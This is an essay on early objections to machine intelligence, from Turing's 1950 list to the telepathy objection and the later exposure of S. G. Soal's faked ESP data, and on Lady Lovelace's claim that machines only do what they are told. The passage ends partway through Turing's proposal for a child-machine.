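# Objections to machine intelligence that pioneers took seriously and later dropped

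## Turing's list of 1950 and four questions to ask of each objection

Objections to machine intelligence are arguments that no machine could think, however well built. They predate the computer but became pressing in the late 1940s, when the first electronic computers began to work and newspapers called them "electronic brains". Some of the people who raised or weighed these arguments were pioneers, who helped found computing or artificial intelligence (AI) or later led one of AI's main approaches. Over the following decades the field dropped most of the arguments, meaning that its main writing stopped defending or answering them, whether or not anyone had refuted them.

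The standard list of objections comes from Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician who gave computation its modern definition in 1936 and worked on one of the first computers at Manchester University from 1948. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a test for machine thinking, predicted how well computers would do on it, and replied to nine objections. The objections and replies fill nearly half of the paper.

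### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This is roughly what people now call the Turing test, in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person through typed messages.

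Typing takes looks, voice and strength out of the contest. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a chess move or a sum, but cannot ask anyone to run a race. (One of Turing's specimen questions is 34957 plus 70764. The answer comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, as a person's might be.)

Turing meant success in the game to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does, and such a machine would lose. Scholars disagree about whether he wanted anyone to run the test. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, defends it as a satisfactory test for the real world. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that Turing kept changing the players and left most of the conditions open, and concludes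 that he was conducting a thought experiment. On either reading, the game turns some objections into claims about what a machine could never type. Objections that cannot be put that way amount to a rejection of the test.

### One computer that can mimic the others

Turing let only digital computers play. He classed them as discrete-state machines, which move by jumps between a finite number of distinct states, and his example was a wheel that clicks round through a third of a turn every second. A lever can stop it, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. A small table describes the machine completely:

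| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | off |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | off |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | on |

The wheel has three states and the Manchester computer had about 2^165,000, but in principle a table of the same kind describes the computer. Turing admitted that, strictly speaking, no discrete-state machines exist, because everything moves continuously. Even a light switch passes through positions between on and off, though for most purposes one can ignore them.

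Anyone who has the table can calculate what the machine will do next. A digital computer can do the same calculation, so with the table, enough storage and enough speed, it can produce the same outputs as the machine. Turing called digital computers "universal" for this reason. The idea goes back to his work of 1936, in which a universal machine reads the table of any other machine and does what that machine would have done, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains.

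Because of universality, an objector has to show that no program could do the task. Pointing to the failings of an existing computer is not enough, since the same computer with more storage, more speed and a different program might not have them. But universality covers only discrete-state machines. Turing did not think the nervous system was one, so a critic could accept everything in the last two paragraphs and still deny that a computer could imitate a person.

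Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Such a machine would fool interrogators at least three times in ten, whereas one that was indistinguishable from a person would fool them half the time, because they could only guess. He also predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion will have altered so much" that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Gonçalves reads this as the first forecast restated in everyday language, but the two seem better kept separate, because either could come true without the other.

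### The nine objections

Turing set out his opponents' case under nine heads:

1. The theological objection: thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines.
2. The "heads in the sand" objection: thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope that there cannot be any.
3. The mathematical objection: Gödel's theorem and related results prove that every such machine must fail on some questions, and the human mind has no such limit.
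4. The argument from consciousness: a machine that writes a sonnet does not equal a brain unless it feels something and knows what it has written.
5. Arguments from various disabilities: a machine will never do X, where X may be falling in love, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong or enjoying strawberries and cream.
6. Lady Lovelace's objection: a machine originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do.
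7. The argument from continuity in the nervous system: nerves do not work in discrete steps, so a machine that does cannot mimic them.
8. The argument from informality of behaviour: no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation, so people are not machines.
9. The argument from extrasensory perception: telepathy is real, and a telepathic person could do things in the game that a computer could not.

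Turing's list does not include the objection that a mind needs a body, which later mattered a good deal. He had the players in his imitation game communicate by typed text so that their bodies would not affect the result.

Turing dismissed the first two objections. The theological argument has two premises, that thinking belongs to the soul and that God has given souls only to human beings. He accepted neither, but he replied as if he did. The second premise is about what God has done, but the conclusion is that no machine could ever think, so the argument needs a limit on God's power that few believers would want to assert. Turing argued that God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a brain fit to serve it, or to a machine. The machine's engineers, like parents, would provide a home for a soul without creating it. This shows only that a thinking machine is possible. A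 believer can accept that and still think God is unlikely to give a machine a soul. Turing more or less conceded this, saying that the likelihood depended on matters in the rest of his paper. His remark about Galileo's time has held up better. People then quoted Joshua and the Psalms against Copernicus. Turing wrote that their argument looks futile with present knowledge, but that without that knowledge "it made a quite different impression".

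Turing thought the "heads in the sand" objection called for consolation more than refutation, and he suggested that its holders look for consolation in the transmigration of souls. His logic was right, since dreading an outcome is no evidence that it is impossible. But the dread was real. Gonçalves found that in June 1949 a Catholic priest writing to *The Times* and an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* both brought up *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel about a revolution of the machines, and urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. Turing doubted that people who held either of these two objections would care about any criterion for thinking, in which case no experiment could have changed their minds.

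Turing argued with the other seven at length. Lady Lovelace's objection got the most room, because the closing part of the paper, on machines that learn, returns to it. The fifth objection is a collection of claims about what machines cannot do. Turing thought people had generalised from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, served one narrow purpose each, and showed little variety of behaviour, often because they could store so little. He also suspected that many of these claims were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness, because if someone explained how a machine might do one of these things, the critic would find the method too base to count.

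### The quarrel behind the paper

Real people had made most of these arguments. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces Turing's paper to his dispute with three older and more eminent men in England from 1946 to 1950.

Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computer pioneer, objected to the phrase "electronic brain" in *The Times* in November 1946. In *The Daily Telegraph* the same day, Turing looked forward to a time, possibly in thirty years, when asking a machine a question would be as easy as asking a person. Hartree told the *Telegraph* that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". Three months later, Turing told the London Mathematical Society that his answer to the claim that machines only follow instructions was to build one that learns from experience. In a 1949 book, Hartree quoted Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, Charles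 Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer.

The second critic was Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Turing's university. *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949) protested against likening the new machines to brains. When *The Times* reported his demand for a sonnet written from real feeling, Turing told the newspaper that a machine's sonnet "will be better appreciated by another machine".

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, was the third. He circulated a statement in September 1949 arguing from Gödel's theorem that a machine cannot represent the mind, and the Manchester philosophers met to discuss it on 27 October. In the minutes of that meeting, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing replies that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. The argument continued at another meeting in December.

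Gonçalves traces the sixth objection to Hartree, the fourth, the seventh and much of the fifth to Jefferson, and the third and the eighth to Polanyi. The case for Polanyi is the weakest, because Turing names Hartree and Jefferson in the paper but not him, and had already dealt with an argument from Gödel in a 1947 lecture. Polanyi may also have prompted Turing's move from chess to conversation. Turing had used chess as his example of machine intelligence for years, but he switched within months of Polanyi dismissing it on the grounds that people can write down its rules.

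Robin Gandy, a logician and close friend of Turing's, recalled in 1996 that Turing intended the paper less as deep philosophy than as "propaganda" to persuade people that computers could do more than calculate. He said Turing read passages aloud to him "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, but the paper supports his account. In it, Turing admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments and calls two of his own analogies "recitations tending to produce belief".

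Turing wrote as a propagandist, so his account of his opponents' views may not be reliable. He feared that he would "hardly do it justice" when he put the argument from informality into a short syllogism. Polanyi made the case more carefully in his typescript, which Blum (2010) printed in full in *Michael Polanyi*, using examples from the work of judges and a passage from Kant.

### Who believed what

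Turing's list consists mostly of objections that pioneers did not hold themselves. Hartree did hold Lovelace's objection, at least about the machines of his day. Turing set out the mathematical objection and the argument from consciousness to answer them. Polanyi and Jefferson believed them, but neither man founded computing or AI. The argument from telepathy is harder to classify, because Turing presented it as an opponent's but called it "quite a strong one".

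Pioneers took up other objections later. Turing ended his paper by recommending two routes to machine intelligence, one through abstract tasks such as chess and the other through a machine with good sense organs that learns English as a child does. Decades later Rodney Brooks, who built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that AI had "all but ignored" the second route.

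### The four questions

Four questions, answered with dates wherever dates exist, bring out what happened to each objection.

1. What did it rest on? The support might be data, a theorem, the machines of the day or a picture of the mind. Data can turn out to be false and machines improve. A theorem stays true, so if an argument from one fails, it fails at the step from the theorem to minds. A picture of the mind is the hardest of these to test.
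2. Who held it, and how firmly? Polanyi wrote of his argument from Gödel, "I regard this argument as conclusive." Hartree was far more cautious, and said that Lovelace's remark did not rule out a future machine that would "think for itself". Jefferson shifted. Notes of a lecture he gave in February 1952, which Blum also printed, have him granting that machines think, "of a sort", while still denying that they produce anything new. By 1960 Jefferson was describing his 1949 lecture as "a protest against jumping to conclusions".
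3. Did people drop it before or after the evidence against it arrived? Evidence here means a new result, experiment, working machine or argument that bears on whether the objection is true.
4. Did it return? An objection that comes back may never have met any evidence against it, or newer machines may have given it fresh support.

The third question is the most useful for distinguishing evidence from fashion. Fashion here means a change in what researchers pursue or say that no new evidence explains. If researchers stopped discussing an objection ten years before anyone produced a reason to reject it, that reason did not cause them to stop.

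The test is much less reliable in the other direction, because researchers may drop an objection after the evidence arrives but for other reasons. This debate lost three of its main participants in seven years, which would have quieted it whatever the merits of the arguments. Turing, who had already turned to the mathematics of biological growth, died in 1954, Hartree in 1958 and Jefferson in 1961.

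Gonçalves reports that in 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, declined to go over Turing's replies again because he considered them "a satisfactory refutation of many such objections". No machine's success could have persuaded Minsky of this. Two other founders, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, had written eleven years earlier that no existing machine could even make a start on Turing's test, and the machines of 1967 were still nowhere near passing it. This does not mean he was following a fashion, since arguments are also evidence and Turing's had been in print for seventeen years. Whether they justified Minsky's confidence depends on how good each reply was, which can't be determined from the order of events.

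## Telepathy: an objection that rested on faked data

The last of the nine objections Turing considered now looks the oddest. It rested on extrasensory perception (ESP), a supposed ability to learn things without using the senses. Turing counted four kinds: telepathy (reading another mind), clairvoyance (perceiving hidden things), precognition (perceiving the future) and psychokinesis (moving things by thought). He would have liked to discredit them all, but wrote that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming". Some of the most admired evidence of the time came from an experimenter who had faked at least part of it, though nobody convincingly proved this until the 1970s.

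### A telepath, a computer and a pack of cards

One of Turing's two arguments was that telepathy, if real, would overturn much more than psychology. The idea that our bodies move only by the known laws of physics, plus some similar laws not yet discovered, "would be one of the first to go". Anyone who expected a machine to match a brain was relying on that idea. Turing called this argument "quite a strong one". He considered the reply that scientific theories still work in practice despite ESP, so one can ignore it, but found this "rather cold comfort" because thinking might be exactly where ESP matters.

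In the other argument, a man who is good at receiving telepathic messages plays the imitation game against a digital computer. The interrogator holds up a series of 400 playing cards, unseen by either player, and asks each of them for the suit. The man gets 130 right. The computer can only guess and gets perhaps 104 right, so the interrogator can tell which one is the computer.

Turing then supposed that the computer picks its answers with a random number generator. An interrogator with psychokinetic powers, who knows the right suit, might push the generator towards it. The computer would then beat chance too, and the interrogator might be unable to tell the players apart. Or he might identify the computer by clairvoyance, without asking anything. "With ESP anything may happen," Turing wrote. These possibilities seriously weaken the card-guessing argument, because someone who grants all four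 powers has no particular reason to expect the computer to lose.

Turing proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". He compared a telepathic player to one who listens with his ear to the wall while the interrogator talks to himself. The room would block telepathy, just as typing hides voices and looks. This is a fair reply to the card-guessing argument, since a machine that lost only because it could not read minds might still be thinking.

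But the telepathy-proof room doesn't address the general argument, which Turing left unanswered. If people think with the help of some power unknown to physics, a machine without it might fail at ordinary conversation even in such a room.

It is also unclear how anyone would build the room. In 1950 the London mathematician S. G. Soal and a colleague published highly significant scores from tests with the guesser in Antwerp and the senders in London. Anyone who believed those results had little reason to expect walls to block telepathy. It would have been easier to choose human players who scored no better than chance with cards, as nearly everyone Soal had tested did.

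The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* raises a more basic difficulty. If people can be telepathic, computers might be too, since any system advanced enough to hold a human conversation might also have telepathy. To rule this out, the objector must also assume that only brains or souls can be telepathic, which experiments on people cannot establish.

### How much telepathy would break the test

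In Turing's example, someone guessing among four suits would average 100 hits in 400 cards, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ¼ × ¾), or about 8.7. The man's 130 hits are about 3.5 standard deviations above that average, and a pure guesser would score that high roughly once in 2,000 attempts. The computer's 104 hits are consistent with chance.

The interrogator needs far fewer than 400 cards. Turing's forecast allowed him a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Suppose the computer talks so well that the cards are the only clue. The interrogator asks both players about each card, names the higher scorer as the man, and tosses a coin if they tie. If the man's true rate is 32.5 per cent and the computer's is 25 per cent, then after *n* cards the man leads by 0.075*n* on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.64√*n*. The interrogator is right with probability about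 Φ(0.118√*n*), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Soal reported a weaker effect, with hits on about 25 per cent of cards where chance gives 20. The same calculation for both cases gives:

| Cards shown to each player | Correct identification, Turing's telepath | Correct identification, Soal's reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 65% |
| 40 | 77% | 70% |
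| 100 | 88% | 80% |
| 400 | 99% | 96% |

Given the premise that telepathy was real, Turing was right to change the rules. An interrogator using a teleprinter could get through twenty cards in five minutes, at fifteen seconds each. With a telepath as good as Turing's, card questions alone would have raised the interrogator's chance of a correct identification to the 70 per cent limit, and any slip in the computer's conversation would have raised it further.

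### Was he joking?

Turing's tone is the first thing that suggests he was joking. He wrote that once one accepts telepathy, it is not a very big step to believe in "ghosts and bogies". The psychokinetic interrogator and the telepathy-proof room both read like comedy, and this may be one of the passages that made Turing giggle when he read to Gandy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the passage may be tongue-in-cheek, but that if so, Turing signposted it poorly.

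Turing's invented scores suggest that he wasn't joking. His telepath gets 30 per cent more hits than chance would give, close to the roughly 25 per cent more that Soal's subjects got. Someone making fun of telepathy would more likely have had the man name every card correctly. A joke also wouldn't explain Turing's remark about cold comfort, which makes the objection harder to answer.

The general argument was also respectable at the time. In October 1949, a year before Turing's paper appeared, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1949) argued in *The Relevance of Psychical Research to Philosophy* that psychical research matters to philosophy because it bears on "limiting principles", which people take for granted in all their practical activities and scientific theories. One such principle, which telepathy would violate, is that minds communicate only through physical intermediaries such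 as ears, mouths and air. Turing may or may not have read Broad, but his worry about the laws of physics is close to Broad's.

Turing most likely believed the evidence and had fun with the consequences. Even if he believed none of it, he was describing an argument that serious people of his time accepted.

### What a reader in 1950 had to go on

Turing cited no experiments. The two famous bodies of work were by Soal and by J. B. Rhine, a psychologist at Duke University.

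Rhine used packs of 25 cards with five symbols, so a guesser averages five hits per pack by chance. The New York Review of Books describes his most respected series. His assistant J. G. Pratt and the guesser Hubert Pearce synchronised their watches. Pearce then walked to a cubicle in the library and wrote down his guesses, while Pratt, in his office, laid one card face down each minute. Each man made duplicate records. Rhine concluded that at least a fifth of the people of Durham, North Carolina, had some such ability.

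According to an article from the Center for Inquiry (1984), after Rhine's book came out in 1934, investigators in five psychology departments used his tests on very large samples and found no one who could beat chance. Time's *Unconscious Whispering* reported an explanation from John Kennedy, a Stanford researcher, who thought that a sender concentrating on a symbol might whisper it without knowing. All this was public well before 1950, so Rhine's results alone could not justify calling the evidence "overwhelming".

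Soal's results were better evidence, partly because he had begun as one of Rhine's fiercest critics. Between 1934 and 1939 he tested 160 people, including students, professional clairvoyants and a medium who had done very well in Rhine's tests, and they scored at chance. Then a colleague urged him to compare each guess with the cards just before and after the target. According to the statistician Christopher Scott (1988) in *S.G. Soal*, Soal reluctantly did so and found that two people, Basil Shackleton and Gloria Stewart, had beaten chance.

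Searching old data in this way can turn up patterns by luck, but Soal went on to run new experiments. The sittings with Shackleton lasted from 1941 to 1943. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, an article in the online reference work of the Society for Psychical Research, describes the procedure:

1. Before the sitting, Soal filled the target columns of the score sheets with a random series of the digits 1 to 5.
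2. An experimenter sat opposite the sender with a screen between them. The sender had five animal cards in a row, which she had shuffled so that only she knew their order.
3. For each guess, the experimenter called out and held up the next digit at a hole in the screen. A 2 meant the second card in the sender's row.
4. Shackleton, in the next room with the door open, wrote down a letter for the animal he thought it was.
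5. After fifty guesses, the experimenters converted his letters into digits and counted the matches.

The person calling out did not know which animal a digit stood for, so his voice could not give it away. The results were also regular, as one would expect of a real effect. Shackleton scored above chance on the card one ahead, and when the experimenters doubled the pace, he did so on the card two ahead. When the sender touched the cards without knowing which was which, Shackleton's scores fell to chance. In some sessions an experimenter picked each target at the last moment by drawing a counter from a bag. Witnesses attended, and after each session Soal's team posted a handwritten copy of the score sheets to Broad in Cambridge.

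Stewart's scores were just as good. She made over 33,000 guesses and got 25 per cent right, about 23 standard deviations above chance. Luck was never a plausible explanation for scores like these, so doubts had to be about honesty or sensory leaks. Soal and his co-worker Frederick Bateman fully described her tests only in a 1954 book, so her tests cannot have been Turing's main evidence in 1950.

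Soal's precautions guarded the experiment against tampering by almost anyone but himself. He prepared the target lists alone. His colleague K. M. Goldney tried to persuade him to let others test Shackleton, mostly without success. He did not tell the public that the main sender, Rita Elliott, had become his wife.

Still, the evidence also impressed distinguished scholars such as Broad. In 1944 he published a paper in the journal *Philosophy* on "The Experimental Establishment of Telepathic Precognition", based on the Shackleton sittings. The Skeptic's Dictionary quotes him calling Soal's results "outstanding". *Ghosts among the philosophers*, by the philosopher Matyáš Moravec, shows that such interest was ordinary in Cambridge, where Turing had been a student and a fellow. Scholars connected with Trinity College had founded the Society for Psychical Research in 1882, and it elected Broad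 president twice. Broad proposed a second dimension of time, in which the future already exists, partly to explain how anyone could foresee it.

Moravec also discusses Casimir Lewy, a student of Broad's who later became an influential philosopher of logic. In 1942 Lewy submitted a doctoral thesis on whether it makes sense to say that one will survive one's own death. In it he attacked two theories of ghosts, including one of Broad's, purely by analysing their language. When he turned the thesis into two papers for leading journals, he removed every reference to psychical research. Lewy badly needed an academic job at the time, and Moravec suggests that the association might have been too risky for him, though Broad, who already had a chair, could take that risk.

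A reader in 1950 could reasonably have thought there was a serious case for telepathy, but Turing's word "overwhelming" was too strong. Other researchers had failed to replicate Rhine's results, and accepting Soal's best results required trusting him.

### How the evidence collapsed

In August 1955 George Price, a medical researcher at the University of Minnesota, attacked both men in the journal *Science*. Price had believed in ESP until he read David Hume, who argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Time reported that he concluded that any results not explained by clerical errors, statistical errors or sensory clues must come from "deliberate fraud or mildly abnormal mental conditions". He described several ways in which Soal could have cheated with the help of two others. He wanted an experiment that people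 could accept without trusting anyone's honesty, run before a committee of twelve, eleven of them hostile to parapsychology.

Price had no evidence that Soal had cheated, and critics used this against him in *Science* in January 1956. Paul Meehl and Scriven (1956), in *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, wrote that Price's argument needed two assumptions: that ESP is incompatible with modern science, and that modern science is complete and correct. They rejected both. By the same reasoning, they said, someone could have called Michelson and Morley liars, because their experiment on the speed of light contradicted the physics of the day. Price answered in *Where Is the Definitive Experiment* that they had misread him and that his proposals for new experiments mattered most.

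Rhine called the attack "a good event for parapsychology" in *Comments on Science and the Supernatural*. Opinion was less one-sided then than it later became. An editorial in the same issue, *Extrasensory Perception* (1956), noted that Soal's and Rhine's data had convinced many former sceptics, and cited Soal himself as "a stellar example". The physicist P. W. Bridgman preferred doubting his own understanding of probability to believing in ESP.

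Meehl and Scriven's logic was stronger than Price's. They also complained that Price had not tried to verify his charges, but Soal was making verification very hard. In 1956, under pressure to show his original Shackleton records, Soal said that he had lost them on a train. A more serious admission followed in 1960, that Gretl Albert, one of the senders, had reported seeing him change 1s into 4s and 5s on a score sheet. Goldney had written a full account at the time, but according to Scott, Soal had kept it out of print by threatening to sue for libel.

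Some critics were wrong about how the fraud worked. C. E. M. Hansel (1959), in *Experimental Evidence for Extra-Sensory-Perception*, claimed that the results must have had a normal explanation. He suspected the senders of secretly substituting cards, but Soal showed that this could not account for all the results.

Price later changed his mind. In *Apology to Rhine and Soal*, published in *Science*, Price (1972) wrote that a year of letters from Rhine had convinced him that he had been "highly unfair" to Rhine. He wrote only that he suspected he had been similarly unfair to Soal.

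The first strong evidence against Soal appeared the next year. Scott and his colleague P. Haskell worked out what traces the tampering Albert described would have left in the surviving copies. If Soal had turned 1s into 4s and 5s to match Shackleton's guesses, there should be too many hits on 4 and 5, and too few 1s among the targets where Shackleton had guessed 4 or 5. Roe (2019), in *Das Problem des Betrugs in der Parapsychologie*, reports that both effects showed up dramatically in three of the forty sittings, including the one Albert had described, and were large enough to explain all the apparent telepathy in those three. Even so, almost every parapsychologist who commented stood by Soal.

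A 1978 paper by Betty Markwick changed their minds. Markwick had been trying to trace Soal's target digits to the table of logarithms he said he had taken them from. Instead she found that he had sometimes reused series of up to 25 digits from earlier sheets. The reuse alone could have been innocent laziness, but some of the repeated series had extra digits inserted, and about three-quarters of the extra digits were hits, where chance would give one in five. Without them, according to *The ESP Experiments of Soal*, the scores fall to chance. Soal had probably left gaps or easily altered digits in his lists, then filled in or changed them once he knew the guesses.

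Markwick's direct evidence covers little of the experiment. Roderick Garton (2010), in *Soal's Target Digits*, counts 13 affected runs out of 529. Markwick herself later called fraud "virtually conclusive" for some runs in two of the forty sittings, and said the evidence only suggested it in six more. Garton also found signs that Soal had taken his digits from the logarithm tables after all. The experiment still can't support telepathy, because Soal prepared the targets and controlled the records, and evidence that he altered some of them is enough reason not to rely on the rest.

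The Stewart experiments took longer to discredit. Markwick and Donald West, a researcher at the Society for Psychical Research, published their study of her records in 2018. They found that most of the supposed originals were copies Soal had made in the 1950s. On some, he had begun to write the year as "50" and corrected it to "40". Faint dents in the paper showed that he had written one copy on top of the blank sheet he used for the next. When Bateman saw a signature in his name on one of the copies, he said it was a forgery.

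Rhine's record is better than Soal's, though still not good. Nobody has shown that he faked his results. In *The Experiment Should Fit the Hypothesis*, Rhine claimed that one could set aside all his own work and Soal's without seriously weakening the case for ESP. But Scott, who had been one of Soal's accusers, thought that every remaining experiment had weaker controls than the Shackleton series.

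### Did AI researchers wait for the proof?

In the year Markwick's paper came out, the statistician Persi Diaconis (1978) wrote in *Science* that the validity of Soal's experiment was "still being debated". An AI researcher who gave up the telepathy objection because of proven fraud should therefore have done so in the 1970s, probably after 1978.

There is little record of who was still answering the objection before then. Michael Scriven, Meehl's co-author, was a philosopher who also wrote about machine minds. He defended research on ESP in 1956, but he was replying to Price and did not discuss computers there. Marvin Minsky came closer in 1967, eleven years before Markwick's paper, when he remarked that Turing had satisfactorily refuted many such objections. He did not single out telepathy, though, and it would be an odd example of a refutation, since Turing had accepted the evidence for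 it and changed the rules of his test.

If other AI researchers had also stopped discussing telepathy by the late 1960s, Markwick's work cannot be the reason. They could still have had reasons other than fashion. They may have known about the failed repeats of the 1930s or found Price's argument from Hume convincing, and either would count as evidence. They may also have been satisfied with the telepathy-proof room, or seen little point in worrying about a telepathic opponent while programs could not match an ordinary one.

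Embarrassment is another possible cause, as Lewy's case shows. He removed psychical research from his papers in the 1940s, when the Shackleton results were new and nobody had publicly accused Soal of anything. What he was willing to say had changed, without any new evidence. His published papers don't reveal this, so Moravec had to compare them with the thesis and read Lewy's letters to his teachers. Without similar drafts or letters from AI researchers, their silence on telepathy could have any of these causes.

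ESP returned to a leading journal in 2011 with *Feeling the Future*, in which the American psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants. In one of them, people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after the guess. For erotic pictures they were right 53.07 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues repeated this experiment in several laboratories and published the result in 2023. Believers and sceptics had agreed on the design in advance, and the data went into a public archive as they came in. Over 37,836 guesses the success rate was 49.89 per cent. If the true rate were 53 per cent, the expected result would have been more than eleven standard deviations above chance.

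The telepathy objection to machine intelligence did not return with Bem's experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names no modern defender of it and calls Turing's paragraphs on ESP the strangest part of his paper.

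## Lady Lovelace: a machine can do only what it is told

People still argue that machines cannot think because they can do only what they are told. The objection goes back to a remark that Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), an English mathematician, published in 1843. She made it in the notes she added to her translation of an article about Babbage's Analytical Engine. Her notes ran longer than the article. A century later, builders of the first electronic computers made the same point to assure the public that their machines did not think.

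### The remark in its place

Lovelace opened the last of her notes by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. People tend to overrate a new subject, she wrote, and then undervalue it once it disappoints them. She wrote that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

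The rest of the note is less dismissive. Lovelace expected the engine to advance science indirectly, because mathematicians would have to recast their formulae for it and would see them in a new light. She also left open whether such an engine could follow analysis in its whole extent. She thought only a working engine, and experience of its results, could settle this to everyone's satisfaction.

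She also recognized that the people who give the orders might not know the answers. Astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 coefficients in the theory of the moon's motion, and by her count the calculations agreed exactly on only 101. She thought the engine would remove the errors. She wrote that one could even make up a rule for a series and get numbers from the engine that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she expected this to have little practical use. In another note she imagined the engine composing music, provided someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could use.

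Her main example was a plan for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each depends on the ones before. At one step the engine tests whether a result is zero. If it is, the engine has finished with that number and can start on the next. If the result is greater than zero, the engine continues calculating the same number. It follows one course or the other without human intervention, but Lovelace had specified both in advance.

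### Hartree's use of it

Douglas Hartree held the view before he knew the quotation. In a November 1946 letter to *The Times*, quoted by Gonçalves, he wrote that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". On BBC radio a month later, according to Jones (2016) in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, he allowed computers "a limited amount of judgement", meaning that they could choose their next step by testing, say, whether one number was bigger than another. Lovelace's plan for the Bernoulli numbers included the same kind of step. Hartree still objected to the term "electronic brain", because the programmer had to work out every possible course beforehand.

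Hartree later came across Lovelace's notes and quoted them in his 1949 book. He seems to have been the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to mention her in print. In the passage, which Gonçalves reprints, he wrote that the designer and the operator must do all the thinking before the machine starts. But he was describing machines that existed or were being designed. He left open whether someone might build one with a "conditioned reflex", which could serve as a basis for learning. Gonçalves reads this reservation as a response to Turing, who two years earlier had called for a machine that learns from experience.

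Hartree and Turing also wanted computers for different things. Gonçalves notes in *Lady Lovelace's Objection* that Hartree looked forward to fast calculation for physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing had biology and cognition in mind. Someone who wants a table of shell trajectories has no use for an original machine and would treat anything unexpected it did as a fault.

### Three claims under one name

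People use Lovelace's name for at least three claims:

- A machine does only what someone has ordered it to do.
- A machine never surprises the people who gave the orders.
- A machine never originates anything.

The claim that a machine can do only what it is told is true more or less by definition. Turing granted it in 1947, saying that a computer that departs from its instructions has made a mistake. But it supports either of the other claims only if we also assume that whoever gives an order knows what will come of it.

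Turing attacked that premise in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951. Lovelace had written that the engine can do whatever we know how to order. Turing thought it was false that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order, though her remark is easily read that way. We order everything a machine does, but we may have no idea what our orders will lead to, just as someone can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination.

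Turing said that if a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something. He needed the word "interesting" because a machine that prints random digits also does things nobody anticipated.

### Turing's replies of 1950

Turing's (1950) replies to Lovelace vary a good deal in strength. His argument from universality is ingenious but proves the least. He supposes that some discrete-state machine can think for itself. The Analytical Engine was universal by Turing's definition, so in principle it could have mimicked that machine, and it may therefore have had, in a sense, the property that Lovelace saw no evidence of. But an opponent would reject the initial supposition that such a machine is possible.

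Turing's reply about surprise is the best known. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. He explained that he calculated in a hurry, assumed that two voltages were the same, forgot the assumption, and was then surprised by the result. He expected a critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He replied that finding a person or a book surprising takes the same mental act.

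Surprise is a poor measure of originality, since the weather surprises people too. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it "peculiar" that Turing turned a point about originating into one about surprising him, and that criticism seems right.

Turing was more convincing on why people expect no surprises from machines. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assume, wrongly, that a mind that has a fact also has all its consequences. If this were so, working out consequences would be worthless. But someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still not know whether White can force a win, although the rules settle the question. Lovelace's example of the moon shows that she did not make this mistake.

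Turing suspected that the objection also came partly from pride. In *OK computer*, Schaffer reads Turing's reply as an attack on clever people's snobbery towards mere computation. Turing predicted that when the computer could take over its masters' work, they would "surround the whole of their work with mystery" to protect themselves.

Turing answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If original work must owe nothing to teaching, people may not be capable of it either. A definition that allows for the influence of teaching would not exclude a machine just because it had been instructed.

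Turing saved his most important reply, the one based on learning, for the end of the paper. He granted that a machine usually responds to an idea put into it and then falls quiet, like a struck piano string. He also compared the process to an atomic pile. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that fades, but if the pile is above a critical size, the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds are below the critical size and produce, on average, less than one idea in response to each idea they receive. In a few minds, an idea produces a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could respond in the same way as those few.

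He had no proof that it could, but he had a plan. To write the program for an adult mind by hand would take too long. Turing wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, so sixty people like him would need fifty years to produce the 10^9 digits that he thought might be necessary. He proposed writing a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and teaching it:

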